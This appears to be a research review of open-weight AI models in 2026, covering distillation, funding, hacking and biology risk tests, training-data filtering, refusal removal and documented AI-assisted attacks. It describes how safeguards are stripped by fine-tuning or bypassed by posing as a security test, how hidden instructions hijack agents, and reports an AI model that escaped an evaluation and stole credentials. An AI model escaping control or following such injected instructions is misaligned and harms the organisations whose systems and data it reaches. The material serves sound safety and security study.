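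Distillation could still explain much of how quickly open-weight developers catch up. Reinforcement learning normally requires a developer to build many practice tasks and ways of checking the results. Thompson argues that Chinese developers can save much of this work by using a stronger model as a teacher. In July, Anthropic similarly claimed that distillation cannot put China ahead but can bring it within a few months of the American frontier. For example, if distillation cut a lag of ten months to five, it would halve the gap even though it supplied only a small part of the model's ability.

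ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, seems to have thought distillation was valuable. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*.

Better evidence may come from Anthropic's countermeasures. In October the company said early results showed that they cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. If distillation matters as much as Anthropic believes, Chinese models trained after the countermeasures took effect should fall further behind, unless their developers get around them or turn to other closed models. Interconnects predicts that such changes will not be decisive. Kimi K3.1 Pro, also released in October, is not a conclusive test because it shares a base model with K3 and Moonshot could have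 gathered data for it earlier.

Open-weight developers also learn from one another in this way. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for its own open-weight model, Inkling. If K2.5 had learned from Claude, some of Claude's abilities may have reached an American competitor through a Chinese one.

### Whether open release can pay for frontier training

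Z.ai's accounts offer the most detailed evidence on this question. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 954 million yuan, five times as much as a year earlier. Its gross profit of 252 million yuan covered 12% of its spending on research and development. At the same margin, Z.ai would have needed about 8.5 times the revenue to cover all of that spending, and more to cover sales and administration.

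Z.ai's revenue has been growing fast enough that its gross profit could conceivably cover its research spending. If the company kept up its August revenue rate of $1.6 billion a year for six months, at the same margin, its gross profit would cover about two thirds of what it spent on research in the first half of the year. But research spending rose by a third in a year, and the next model may cost even more.

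Z.ai makes most of its money from selling access, as closed developers do. Services on its own cloud platform brought in 86.5% of revenue, up from 15% a year earlier, while the share from installing models on customers' premises fell from 85% to 13.5%. The published weights earn nothing directly under an MIT licence, but they may bring customers to the platform.

For now investors cover the difference. Moonshot's valuation rose from about $4.3 billion at the end of 2025 to $35 billion around July 2026, more than 100 times its annualised revenue in June. It told investors that month that it planned to list in Hong Kong in as little as six months (Stanciuc 2026, *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months*). By September it had filed confidentially and was seeking money at a valuation of about $50 billion. Interconnects had expected Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding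 trouble as early as late 2026, and weaker models to follow three to nine months later. Moonshot showed no sign of funding trouble in September, but its valuation depends on expected profits and can fall quickly.

Ball calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage further investment in AI infrastructure across the industry. If private companies cannot earn back the cost of frontier models, Ball expects the state to end up providing AI as a public service, which Ball calls "full AI communism". Ball writes that during Ball's time in government, people pressed for a federal data centre, costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where start-ups could train models at a subsidy and then give them away.

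Lambert accepts much of Ball's economic reasoning, including that open-weight models reduce closed developers' margins, which leaves them less to reinvest and makes investors less willing to fund them. But Lambert expects OpenAI and Anthropic to remain among the world's most valuable companies and considers a somewhat slower frontier good for society. Lambert argues that cheaper models would spread AI through more businesses, fewer decisions would rest with a handful of firms, and everyone would have more time to deal with new dangers. Ball and Lambert therefore disagree more about whether slower progress would be a loss than about how open weights affect investment. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) rejects Ball's economics too, arguing that the claims about investment and communism both rest on a misunderstanding of how markets create value.

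Ball's case is weakest where it moves from lower margins to state provision, because it leaves out companies that profit from complements. Nvidia and Amazon can pay for open models with their earnings from chips and cloud services. If open weights reduced total spending on AI infrastructure, Nvidia would be harming its own sales by promoting them. It evidently expects otherwise, or thinks the risk is worth taking to avoid depending on a few large customers. It is less certain that such companies would pay for training at the frontier, as Amazon's Ergo came out about six months behind it.

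### Developers that keep their best models closed

Alibaba has changed its policy on releasing its largest models more than once. It traditionally published smaller Qwen models and sold access to the largest through its cloud business. In July 2026, days after Kimi K3 appeared, it promised to publish the weights of its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max. Thompson suspects that Xi's speech prompted the decision. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing the weights, and claimed that the model rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's. With that launch, Alibaba returned to the same approach as OpenAI, Google and Meta.

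If developers publish weights because they are behind, as Ball suggests, they should stop once customers will pay for their models anyway. Alibaba's decision on Qwen4-Max fits that prediction, and since Alibaba has its own cloud business, it also needs other companies' machines less. Moonshot fits less well, because it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro even though the model came close to the best closed ones. But Moonshot is still short of processors, and if the cloud companies agree to its terms, it will earn money from the copies they run.

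## Experiments on misuse and on safeguards built in before release

Moonshot cannot recall the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it had to consider before release what a hostile user might do with them. Researchers study this by attacking models themselves, and some developers try to keep dangerous material out of the training data. Most of this work concerns biological weapons and hacking, where developers most fear severe harm.

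### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, developers of open-weight models mostly estimated danger by counting how often a model refused harmful requests. That is a poor measure if users can train the model to stop refusing. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead used the company's own training methods to try to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could. They assumed a technically skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

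The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. This cut refusals almost to zero and barely reduced the model's general ability. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in hacking.

Four tests measured the fine-tuned gpt-oss's skill in biology, including its knowledge of practical techniques that scientists seldom write down and its ability to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. For one test, scientists with PhDs described procedures they had used but could not find online, then wrote questions about what would happen if a step went wrong. The main comparison was with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and lost on the other three. On further tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five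 points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528.

The extra training made almost no difference in hacking. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 practice challenges and tested it on harder ones written for professionals. Its score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve three quarters of them. They also tested models on five simulated computer networks, and none, including o3, completed any of them without hints.

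OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports the internal safety group's conclusion that, even after this training, gpt-oss did not reach the level of danger that OpenAI calls "High" in either field. In biology, "High" means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, so Wallace and colleagues judged that the release would add little risk.

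OpenAI was assessing a model that it wanted to release. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models or give them the same tools, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models already were, which makes the verdict more convincing. The verdict is less convincing because the training sets were fairly small and the tools simple, and an attacker with better ones might have got more out of gpt-oss.

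### How far the result holds in 2026

The finding on gpt-oss does not apply to the open-weight models of 2026. Most of its hacking failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early. Developers have strong commercial reasons to fix these weaknesses, which also make a model a poor coding agent.

UK AISI / CAISI (2026) later jointly assessed Kimi K3 on the 32-step simulated company network that AISI had already used to test GLM-5.2. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

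| Model | Weights published | Test | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, fine-tuned for hacking | August 2025 (original version) | 5 simulated networks | None completed without hints | Wallace and colleagues |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 32-step network | Step 11 on average | UK AISI / CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 32-step network | Step 17 on average, completed in 1 of 10 attempts | UK AISI / CAISI |
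| Best closed US models | – | 32-step network | Step 28.5 on average | UK AISI / CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 13 attack scenarios | 3 completed at least once | AsiaOne |

The tests differ in difficulty, so the table does not give a precise rate of progress. But OpenAI had rated four of its five networks easy, and gpt-oss failed them all even after special training. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network once without being fine-tuned for the purpose. The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone gave it initial access.

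Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.3 remains well behind the best closed models. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai ran a timed test of building attacks. With two hours, GLM-5.3 finished 105 tasks and Anthropic's Mythos 5 finished 181. With six hours, they finished 130 and 247, respectively.

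The biology results are harder to update. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so its results are better evidence of the model's willingness to help than of how useful the help would be.

### Working attacks from published Firefox fixes

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code of a security fix before the version that contains it reaches users. During this interval, known as the patch gap, attackers can study the fix to find the flaw in the version people are still using. This used to take considerable time and expertise, or access to a restricted closed model.

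In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026), Ament, Edelman, Barry and their colleagues at Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could now turn fixes for Firefox, which has about 200 million users, into working attacks. They gave the model only the information that was public when each Firefox version came out. It produced a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, from 156.0 to 158.0.1 (listed in KIberblick, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, 2026). Each attack could have read files on a user's computer once the user opened a web page.

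Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours to find one, and its fastest attempt took 12. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment, so the $1,000 is the cost of each further attack once everything is in place. An attacker starting from nothing would probably pay more for the first.

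The researchers spent roughly another $100,000 trying to attack Google Chrome, without success. They do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger model might have succeeded. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on a separate flaw that was not yet public. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. The fix should make similar attacks harder, so the 100% success rate against six versions may not continue.

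Closed models had reached this level several months earlier. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches, in research covered on 8 June by Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Anthropic counted results patch by patch, while GLM-5.3 could choose among all the fixes available for a version and needed only one successful attack, so the results do not show that GLM-5.3 is the better attacker.

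The main lesson for software makers is to shorten the patch gap. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them from test versions to the main release sooner. Firefox and Chrome release updates every week, which may still be too slow. If Mozilla publishes a fix five days before the next update, an attacker who needs two days to build an exploit has three days to use it. Many organisations remain exposed for longer because their security staff test updates before installing them and some fixes require downtime.

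Keeping source code secret offers only partial protection. Mythos Preview also built eight full exploits from 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose code Microsoft does not publish. Ament and colleagues did not test whether open-weight models could do the same, but they expect this threat to grow.

They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders. The same abilities can help a software maker find flaws in its own code. Axios reported in August that Z.ai claims its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including over 1,000 that it rates critical or high.

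The experiment also provides little evidence of how much open weights add to the danger, because the researchers used GLM-5.3 through hosted services. They described the work as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as real attackers would. No provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's own, stopped them. A more careful host might have closed the account, but an attacker could then have run a private copy of the model.

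### Removing dangerous material from training data

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the dangerous knowledge in its weights. If the developer removes the relevant material from the training data, the model may never acquire that knowledge, and an attacker would have to teach it to the model from scratch.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. They flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of those that often appear in texts relevant to biological threats. This picked out about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. In the strictest version, they dropped every flagged document. In a milder version, they used a small language model to review the flagged documents from the final phase and kept those it classified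 as harmless. This review used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

The researchers tested the models with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology relevant to weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46%, against 25% for random guessing, so they discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version of the test, they scored each answer separately so that the model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably decline.

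The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered subjects. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 training steps, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred. Each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, which would cost roughly $180 at Nebius's current price. The result shows that filtering can defeat a cheap attack, but not how well the models would resist an attacker with the million dollars that OpenAI imagined.

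Users can also undo safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model for ordinary purposes. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Further training on Wikipedia articles quickly made circuit breaking ineffective but did not give the filtered models dangerous knowledge.

Filtering does not help when the user supplies the missing information. The filtered models could answer difficult questions about biological threats if the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, and models with both defences resisted a wider range of attacks than models with either alone. But every combination failed when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the relevant text. This weakness matters less for information that is easy to find, because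 a person who can supply the right document could also read it without a model. It matters more if the hard part is combining many documents or applying them.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on false information about biological threats, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn. This training had no clear benefit over filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subjects.

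OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that partial removal achieves little. The company filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of several biology datasets used in training. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. With both models' refusals removed, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. A model trained on half as many texts about a subject may still learn the main facts. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, tried to remove nearly all the relevant texts.

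The *Deep Ignorance* models were small, and their developers stopped training them once the unfiltered one could answer half the questions on the original biology test. The test measured factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out a project. A much stronger model might infer some of the missing facts from what it had learned about related subjects.

Hacking is also harder to filter out of training data than biology. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a model that is useful to most customers. But finding and exploiting a software flaw depends largely on understanding how programs work, which a coding model has to learn anyway.

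### The reduction in Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability

Moonshot tried this harder kind of removal on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. During training, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws. According to Maier, Moonshot traced the improvement to security material mixed into the general training data and security tasks used in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it planned to publish but kept the general coding tasks.

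Moonshot then compared the two versions on its own test. In each task, the model had to build a working exploit for a recently disclosed flaw in software such as Linux, with the software's defences switched on. The model received a short hint and had three attempts. Constantin also gives results for two other open-weight models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
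| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The removal reversed only about a sixth of the 57-point gain over K3, but it doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. An attacker with the released model could still expect to succeed at about four in five tasks of this kind.

The difference may also be less certain than the percentages suggest. All four match whole numbers of tasks out of 21: 19, 18, 17 and 7. Moonshot may have used a larger multiple of 21, but if there were only 21 tasks, the model's score fell by two tasks after the removal, which could easily be due to chance. The gap between K3 and K3.1 Pro is far too large to be due to chance.

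Moonshot said it aimed to avoid extending the absolute frontier of hacking ability through open weights. It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If so, the company met its stated aim, but the removal contributed to this only if the 90.5% version would have overtaken those closed models.

A comparison with other open-weight models is arguably more relevant, because users can run those models without outside control. By Moonshot's figures, the removal moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek V4.1-Flash to just below it. In this narrow sense, the release did not extend the open-weight frontier either, though the two models would be only one task apart on a 21-task test.

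Independent testing could produce different results. Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, all of which required the attacker to gain the ability to run any code on the target. UK AISI / CAISI found that K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks in ExploitBench, which uses flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The best closed models achieved it on an average of 20. Moonshot's tasks may have been easier, or its hints may have helped a great deal. Either way, a score of 81% on Moonshot's test does not imply the same score on other tests. Before Moonshot released the weights, Ament and colleagues noted that early benchmark results suggested K3.1 Pro might be better than GLM-5.3 at the kind of work they had tested on Firefox.

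Moonshot's aim has a more basic weakness. If each developer only has to stay behind the strongest model already available, every release can pass while the general level of danger keeps rising. Wallace and colleagues warned of this in 2025 and urged developers to consider a model's absolute danger as well as what it adds to existing models. K3.1 Pro, for example, trails DeepSeek's model on Moonshot's test but solves more than twice as many tasks as the open-weight model Moonshot released three months earlier.

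The removal may also be less durable than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot's Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so it started from weights that had already learned a great deal about software. An attacker could fine-tune it on security material to restore what Moonshot left out. Judging by the 90.5% version, such an attacker might gain roughly ten percentage points on this test.

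Moonshot also argues that open weights help defenders, for example when they check old software that is seldom reviewed for security, and that hacking ability should spread gradually. Removing the dangerous training data is consistent with that view, since the removal was never meant to produce a model that could not hack. The comparison may be the most valuable part of the work, because few developers have published results for the same model with and without such data. Maier suggests that others could report these results too.

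### How long refusals last

Anyone with a model's weights and modest technical skill can train away its refusals, usually with little loss of its other abilities. Most users do not have to do this, because others have already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models. For this reason, CAISI treats its tests of GLM-5.2's refusals as a lower limit on how easily someone could misuse the model.

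Recent open-weight models often help with hacking even when their refusal training has not been removed. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 thirty openly malicious requests, and it refused most of them, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop exploits as a technical task. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such tasks either. A model cannot reliably distinguish an attacker from a security professional who asks for the same work.

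Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards. A month after the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed these safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these attacks succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards switched on.

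Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and the attacks that worked on GLM-5.3 may not be the ones most likely to work on Claude. But the finding about GLM-5.3 is consistent with Epoch's experience on Firefox. Claude's results in the comparison also reflect the separate filters around it, which Z.ai can match only on its own service.

Safeguards on closed models also fail. O'Brien and colleagues cite a large body of research in which carefully written prompts drew harmful answers from models trained to refuse them. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that had no refusals, to approximate what an attacker might get from the normal model through clever prompts or by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. The hacking tests did not need a special version because the ordinary o3 refused only 0.7% of the time. Controls on who may use a closed model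 are also imperfect. Anthropic found thousands of fraudulent accounts in its distillation investigation.

The developer of a closed model can still respond to an attacker who gets through, but once someone removes an open-weight model's refusals and shares the altered copy, anyone can download and use it. It therefore makes sense to judge an open-weight model by what it can do without refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and a closed model mainly by how many attackers get through and how quickly the developer stops them.

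Some developers also limit who can use the most dangerous functions. Anthropic offers Mythos 5, a version of Claude Fable 5 without the safeguards against hacking, only to organisations it has vetted. Z.ai announced a similar "trusted access" programme for GLM-5.3, under which only verified users would receive its most sensitive hacking functions. The programme can restrict access to Z.ai's own service, but nobody has to verify their identity to run the published weights.

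Filtering could make this kind of control more effective for closed models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could train a model without dangerous knowledge, then let trusted users connect it to a restricted library of the missing documents. If the same model had open weights, a user could add those documents without permission if they could find them.

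## Recorded misuse and the security of organisations that run the models

Laboratory tests measure what an attacker could do with an open-weight model. They do not measure the marginal risk, which is the danger the release adds, because the same attacker might have done the same with older tools or a closed model. Records of real attacks provide some evidence about marginal risk.

### The marginal-risk framework

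*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for assessing marginal risk. The analyst first names the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, then describes the risk that exists without open-weight models and the defences already in place. The fourth step is to look for evidence that open weights add to that risk. The last two are to work out how easily defenders could deal with the added risk and to state the assumptions behind the answer.

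Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. A study can be right that a model gives accurate information about a dangerous virus but still not establish any added risk if the information is already online. The added risk also depends on what the release is compared with. It may be large compared with search engines and free hacking tools, but small compared with a closed model whose safeguards are easy to get round.

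In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to the automated search for software flaws and judged the added risk from open-weight models low. Attackers, from lone hackers to states, already had free tools such as Metasploit, which security testers use to break into systems, and fuzzers, which feed a program unusual input to make it fail. Defenders could run the same tools on their own software, pay outsiders to report flaws and use several layers of protection so that a single flaw would not let an attacker in. The researchers knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open-weight model to find flaws automatically.

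The evidence of added risk has changed considerably since then. GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Firefox in autumn 2026. In December, AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 at attacking simulated company networks (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). AISI did not have to modify K3.1 Pro or trick it into cooperating, and each successful attack cost about $42. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5, so K3.1 Pro adds considerably to what other attackers can do, even though Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro’s training data.

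Defenders can respond by fixing flaws faster and testing their own systems with the same models, but many organisations lack the staff to do either. The low estimate of 2024 was also based on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the strongest tools, which is harder to justify when a downloadable model performs as well as one reserved for vetted users. The added risk is probably no longer low for attacks on poorly defended networks.

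Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework is not a complete rule for deciding whether to release a model. It does not weigh the risk against the benefits, and it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### Documented attacks

The most detailed public account of an attacker using an open-weight model comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Unit 42 published its findings on 30 July 2026. A Chinese-speaking hacker in Zhuhai sent orders over Telegram to Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a language model run commands on a computer. A DeepSeek model chose the targets and methods.

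In one session in May, the model started with a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 installations online but could not break into any, then switched to a more widely used product, n8n, which automates office work. About 647,000 n8n installations were visible online, 25,209 of them in China. The model sampled about 100 of the Chinese ones, probed around 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. The attack needed a web form that accepted files without a login, and the model never found one.

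The automated part of the campaign therefore did not break into any systems. Working by hand, the same person stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 estimates that the model did hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes, and warns that systems with weaker default settings would have been breached. So far, the case is better evidence that AI speeds up scouting than that it can replace a skilled intruder.

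The hacker reached DeepSeek through the company's own API, so DeepSeek could in principle have seen the requests and closed the account. The hacker had also set up Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had already refused requests and disabled an account it links to the campaign before Unit 42 shared its findings. A closed model with safeguards as weak as DeepSeek's would have been just as useful to the hacker.

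In other attacks, investigators do not know which model the hackers used. In early July 2026, suspected Chinese hackers ran up to eight agents for four days against Taiwanese government systems. They compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, according to findings by the Israeli security company Dream, summarised in *Dark models* (Lee, 2026). Dream could not determine the model. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* attributes the attack to open-source models, but the open-source components it names, Hermes and OpenClaw, are agent programs that can also run closed models. The attackers got round the model's safeguards by describing their work as an authorised security test, which they would not have needed to do with an uncensored copy.

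TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). DeepSeek's models are popular with these hackers, though TeamT5 could not always identify which model they used. It is hard to know how much of the increase AI caused, since the groups might have increased their attacks anyway.

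In two cases from 2025, the evidence linking a particular open-weight model to a campaign is stronger. LameHug, malware that Ukrainian officials linked to the Russian state hacking group APT28, sent requests to Alibaba's Qwen on a hosted service and ran the commands it received. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a wider shift that year from attackers using AI to save time to malware that relies on AI while it runs. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites, had begun writing articles with uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own servers. CopyCop is a rare documented case of someone misusing a self-hosted model.

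Criminals and influence operators use closed models for similar work. In autumn 2025 Anthropic said it had stopped an espionage campaign that used Claude for much of the hacking, though people had to do a significant part. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, run from Cambodia, that used ChatGPT and an automated chatbot to target young men in Indonesia. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who invented American and Chinese immigrant personas, wrote posts with ChatGPT and asked it for code to automate logins on several social networks.

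Some of these users move between models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing and malware and asked it how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek. An attacker banned by one developer may therefore continue the campaign with another model.

### Misuse that nobody sees

Developers of closed models can search their own records for abuse, and several publish what they find. A developer has no such records for a copy that someone runs privately, so outsiders usually learn of abuse only if the user makes a mistake or leaves traces. The host of an open-weight model could watch for abuse but may not look for it or report it. Lee says that the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal incidents involving their products.

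| Incident | Model | How it came to light | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker in Zhuhai | DeepSeek, through the developer's API | The agent put the hacker's files online by mistake | Unit 42 |
| Attack on Taiwan's government | Unidentified | Dream found an online archive of nearly 1,400 files | CyberScoop |
| Chinese state-affiliated groups | DeepSeek and others, not always identified | TeamT5 tracked the groups | Deccan Chronicle |
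| Phishing and malware accounts | ChatGPT | OpenAI found and banned them | OpenAI |
| Fake dating agency | ChatGPT | OpenAI found and banned it | OpenAI |

The number of published cases cannot establish which kind of model criminals use more, because nobody knows what share of criminal campaigns is detected and reported for each kind. Hypothetically, if closed developers reported 20% of the campaigns on their services and outsiders discovered 1% of those using private copies of open-weight models, then out of 100 campaigns of each kind the public would hear of 20 with closed models and one with an open-weight model.

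Investigators can also overestimate the role of open weights. Google found underground services that claimed to run independent models but relied on jailbroken commercial APIs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. One of them, Xanthorox, was advertised as private and self-hosted.

An intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 is another reason not to guess which kind of model is behind an attack. An automated agent stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it did not know whether the agent used a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. The agent was an AI model that had broken out of an evaluation, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, which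 cites OpenAI's account of the incident.

The damage from an attack is usually easier to see than the model used to carry it out. If open weights had caused a very large rise in successful attacks, victims and insurers would probably have noticed the rise, even without knowing the cause. But the available counts are crude. Lee reports that Taiwan recorded about 2.4 million intrusion attempts a day in 2024 and 2.63 million in 2025, a rise of roughly 10%. Most such attempts fail, and the figures predate the open-weight models that did well in the hacking tests of 2026.

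The known cases show that attackers use open-weight models and find them helpful. There are too few cases, and investigators found them too haphazardly, to estimate how common this is. Most also provide little evidence about the particular danger of weights that nobody can recall, because in those cases the attackers used either a hosted copy or an unidentified model.

### Defensive uses

The Hugging Face intrusion is also one of the best examples of open weights helping a defender. To reconstruct the attack, the company's staff needed a model to read more than 17,000 recorded events, including real attack commands and malicious code. They first tried leading closed models, but the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers and finished in hours what they said would usually take days.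 Because the model ran on those servers, the analysis did not send the stolen credentials mentioned in the records outside the company's systems.

Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Closed developers could avoid the problem by approving defenders in advance, as Anthropic does for Mythos 5, but this does not help a company that first applies during an emergency.

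Open weights can also make routine security testing cheaper. AISI estimated that one attempt at its 32-step attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far, but at that price a company could test its network every night. A company can also let the model examine private source code without sending the code to anyone.

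Attackers benefit from the same low prices and need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Defenders do have better access to their own systems, which Kapoor and colleagues considered an important advantage. But finding a flaw helps defenders only if someone fixes it, so organisations that already have capable security staff benefit most.

### Foreign services and local copies

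Concerns about Chinese models often confuse using a developer's service with running its weights. Customers of DeepSeek's API depend on the company to store their data safely. In January 2025 DeepSeek left a database of sensitive data exposed, and the next month South Korea suspended downloads of its chatbot, as Poireault's magazine reported at the time. Such a leak would not expose the data of a company that runs the weights itself.

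Running the weights locally does not change what the model learned in training. If the model follows malicious instructions, gives politically slanted answers or writes insecure code, a local copy will too.

### Security tests of Chinese models

Agent hijacking is a particular danger for organisations that let a model read email or web pages. CAISI explains that an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will process, to make the agent leak data or run malicious code. In jailbreaking, the user tries to get round the model's safeguards. A company whose agent handles incoming email has more reason to worry about hijacking than jailbreaking, while one that offers a public chatbot has to consider both.

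In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. In a simulated environment, agents based on the most secure of them, R1-0528, were 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. In an earlier test by Cisco, DeepSeek's model blocked none of the harmful prompts, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*.

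GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, using the most effective one for each task, and none succeeded. It then used an automated system to tailor attacks to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than other open-weight models but fewer than closed American ones, though this second test covered only one malicious task. CAISI ran the weights on its own servers, so the results apply fairly directly to organisations that self-host.

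CAISI also measured how often models agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked politically sensitive questions. DeepSeek V3.1 did so in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. In a later CAISI evaluation, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

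| Model | Test | Result | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Malicious requests with a common jailbreak | Answered 94% | American models: 8% | CAISI |
| DeepSeek | Harmful prompts (Cisco) | Blocked 0% | GPT-4o: 86%; Gemini: 64% | CSIS |
| GLM-5.2 | Public hijacking attacks | None succeeded | – | CAISI |
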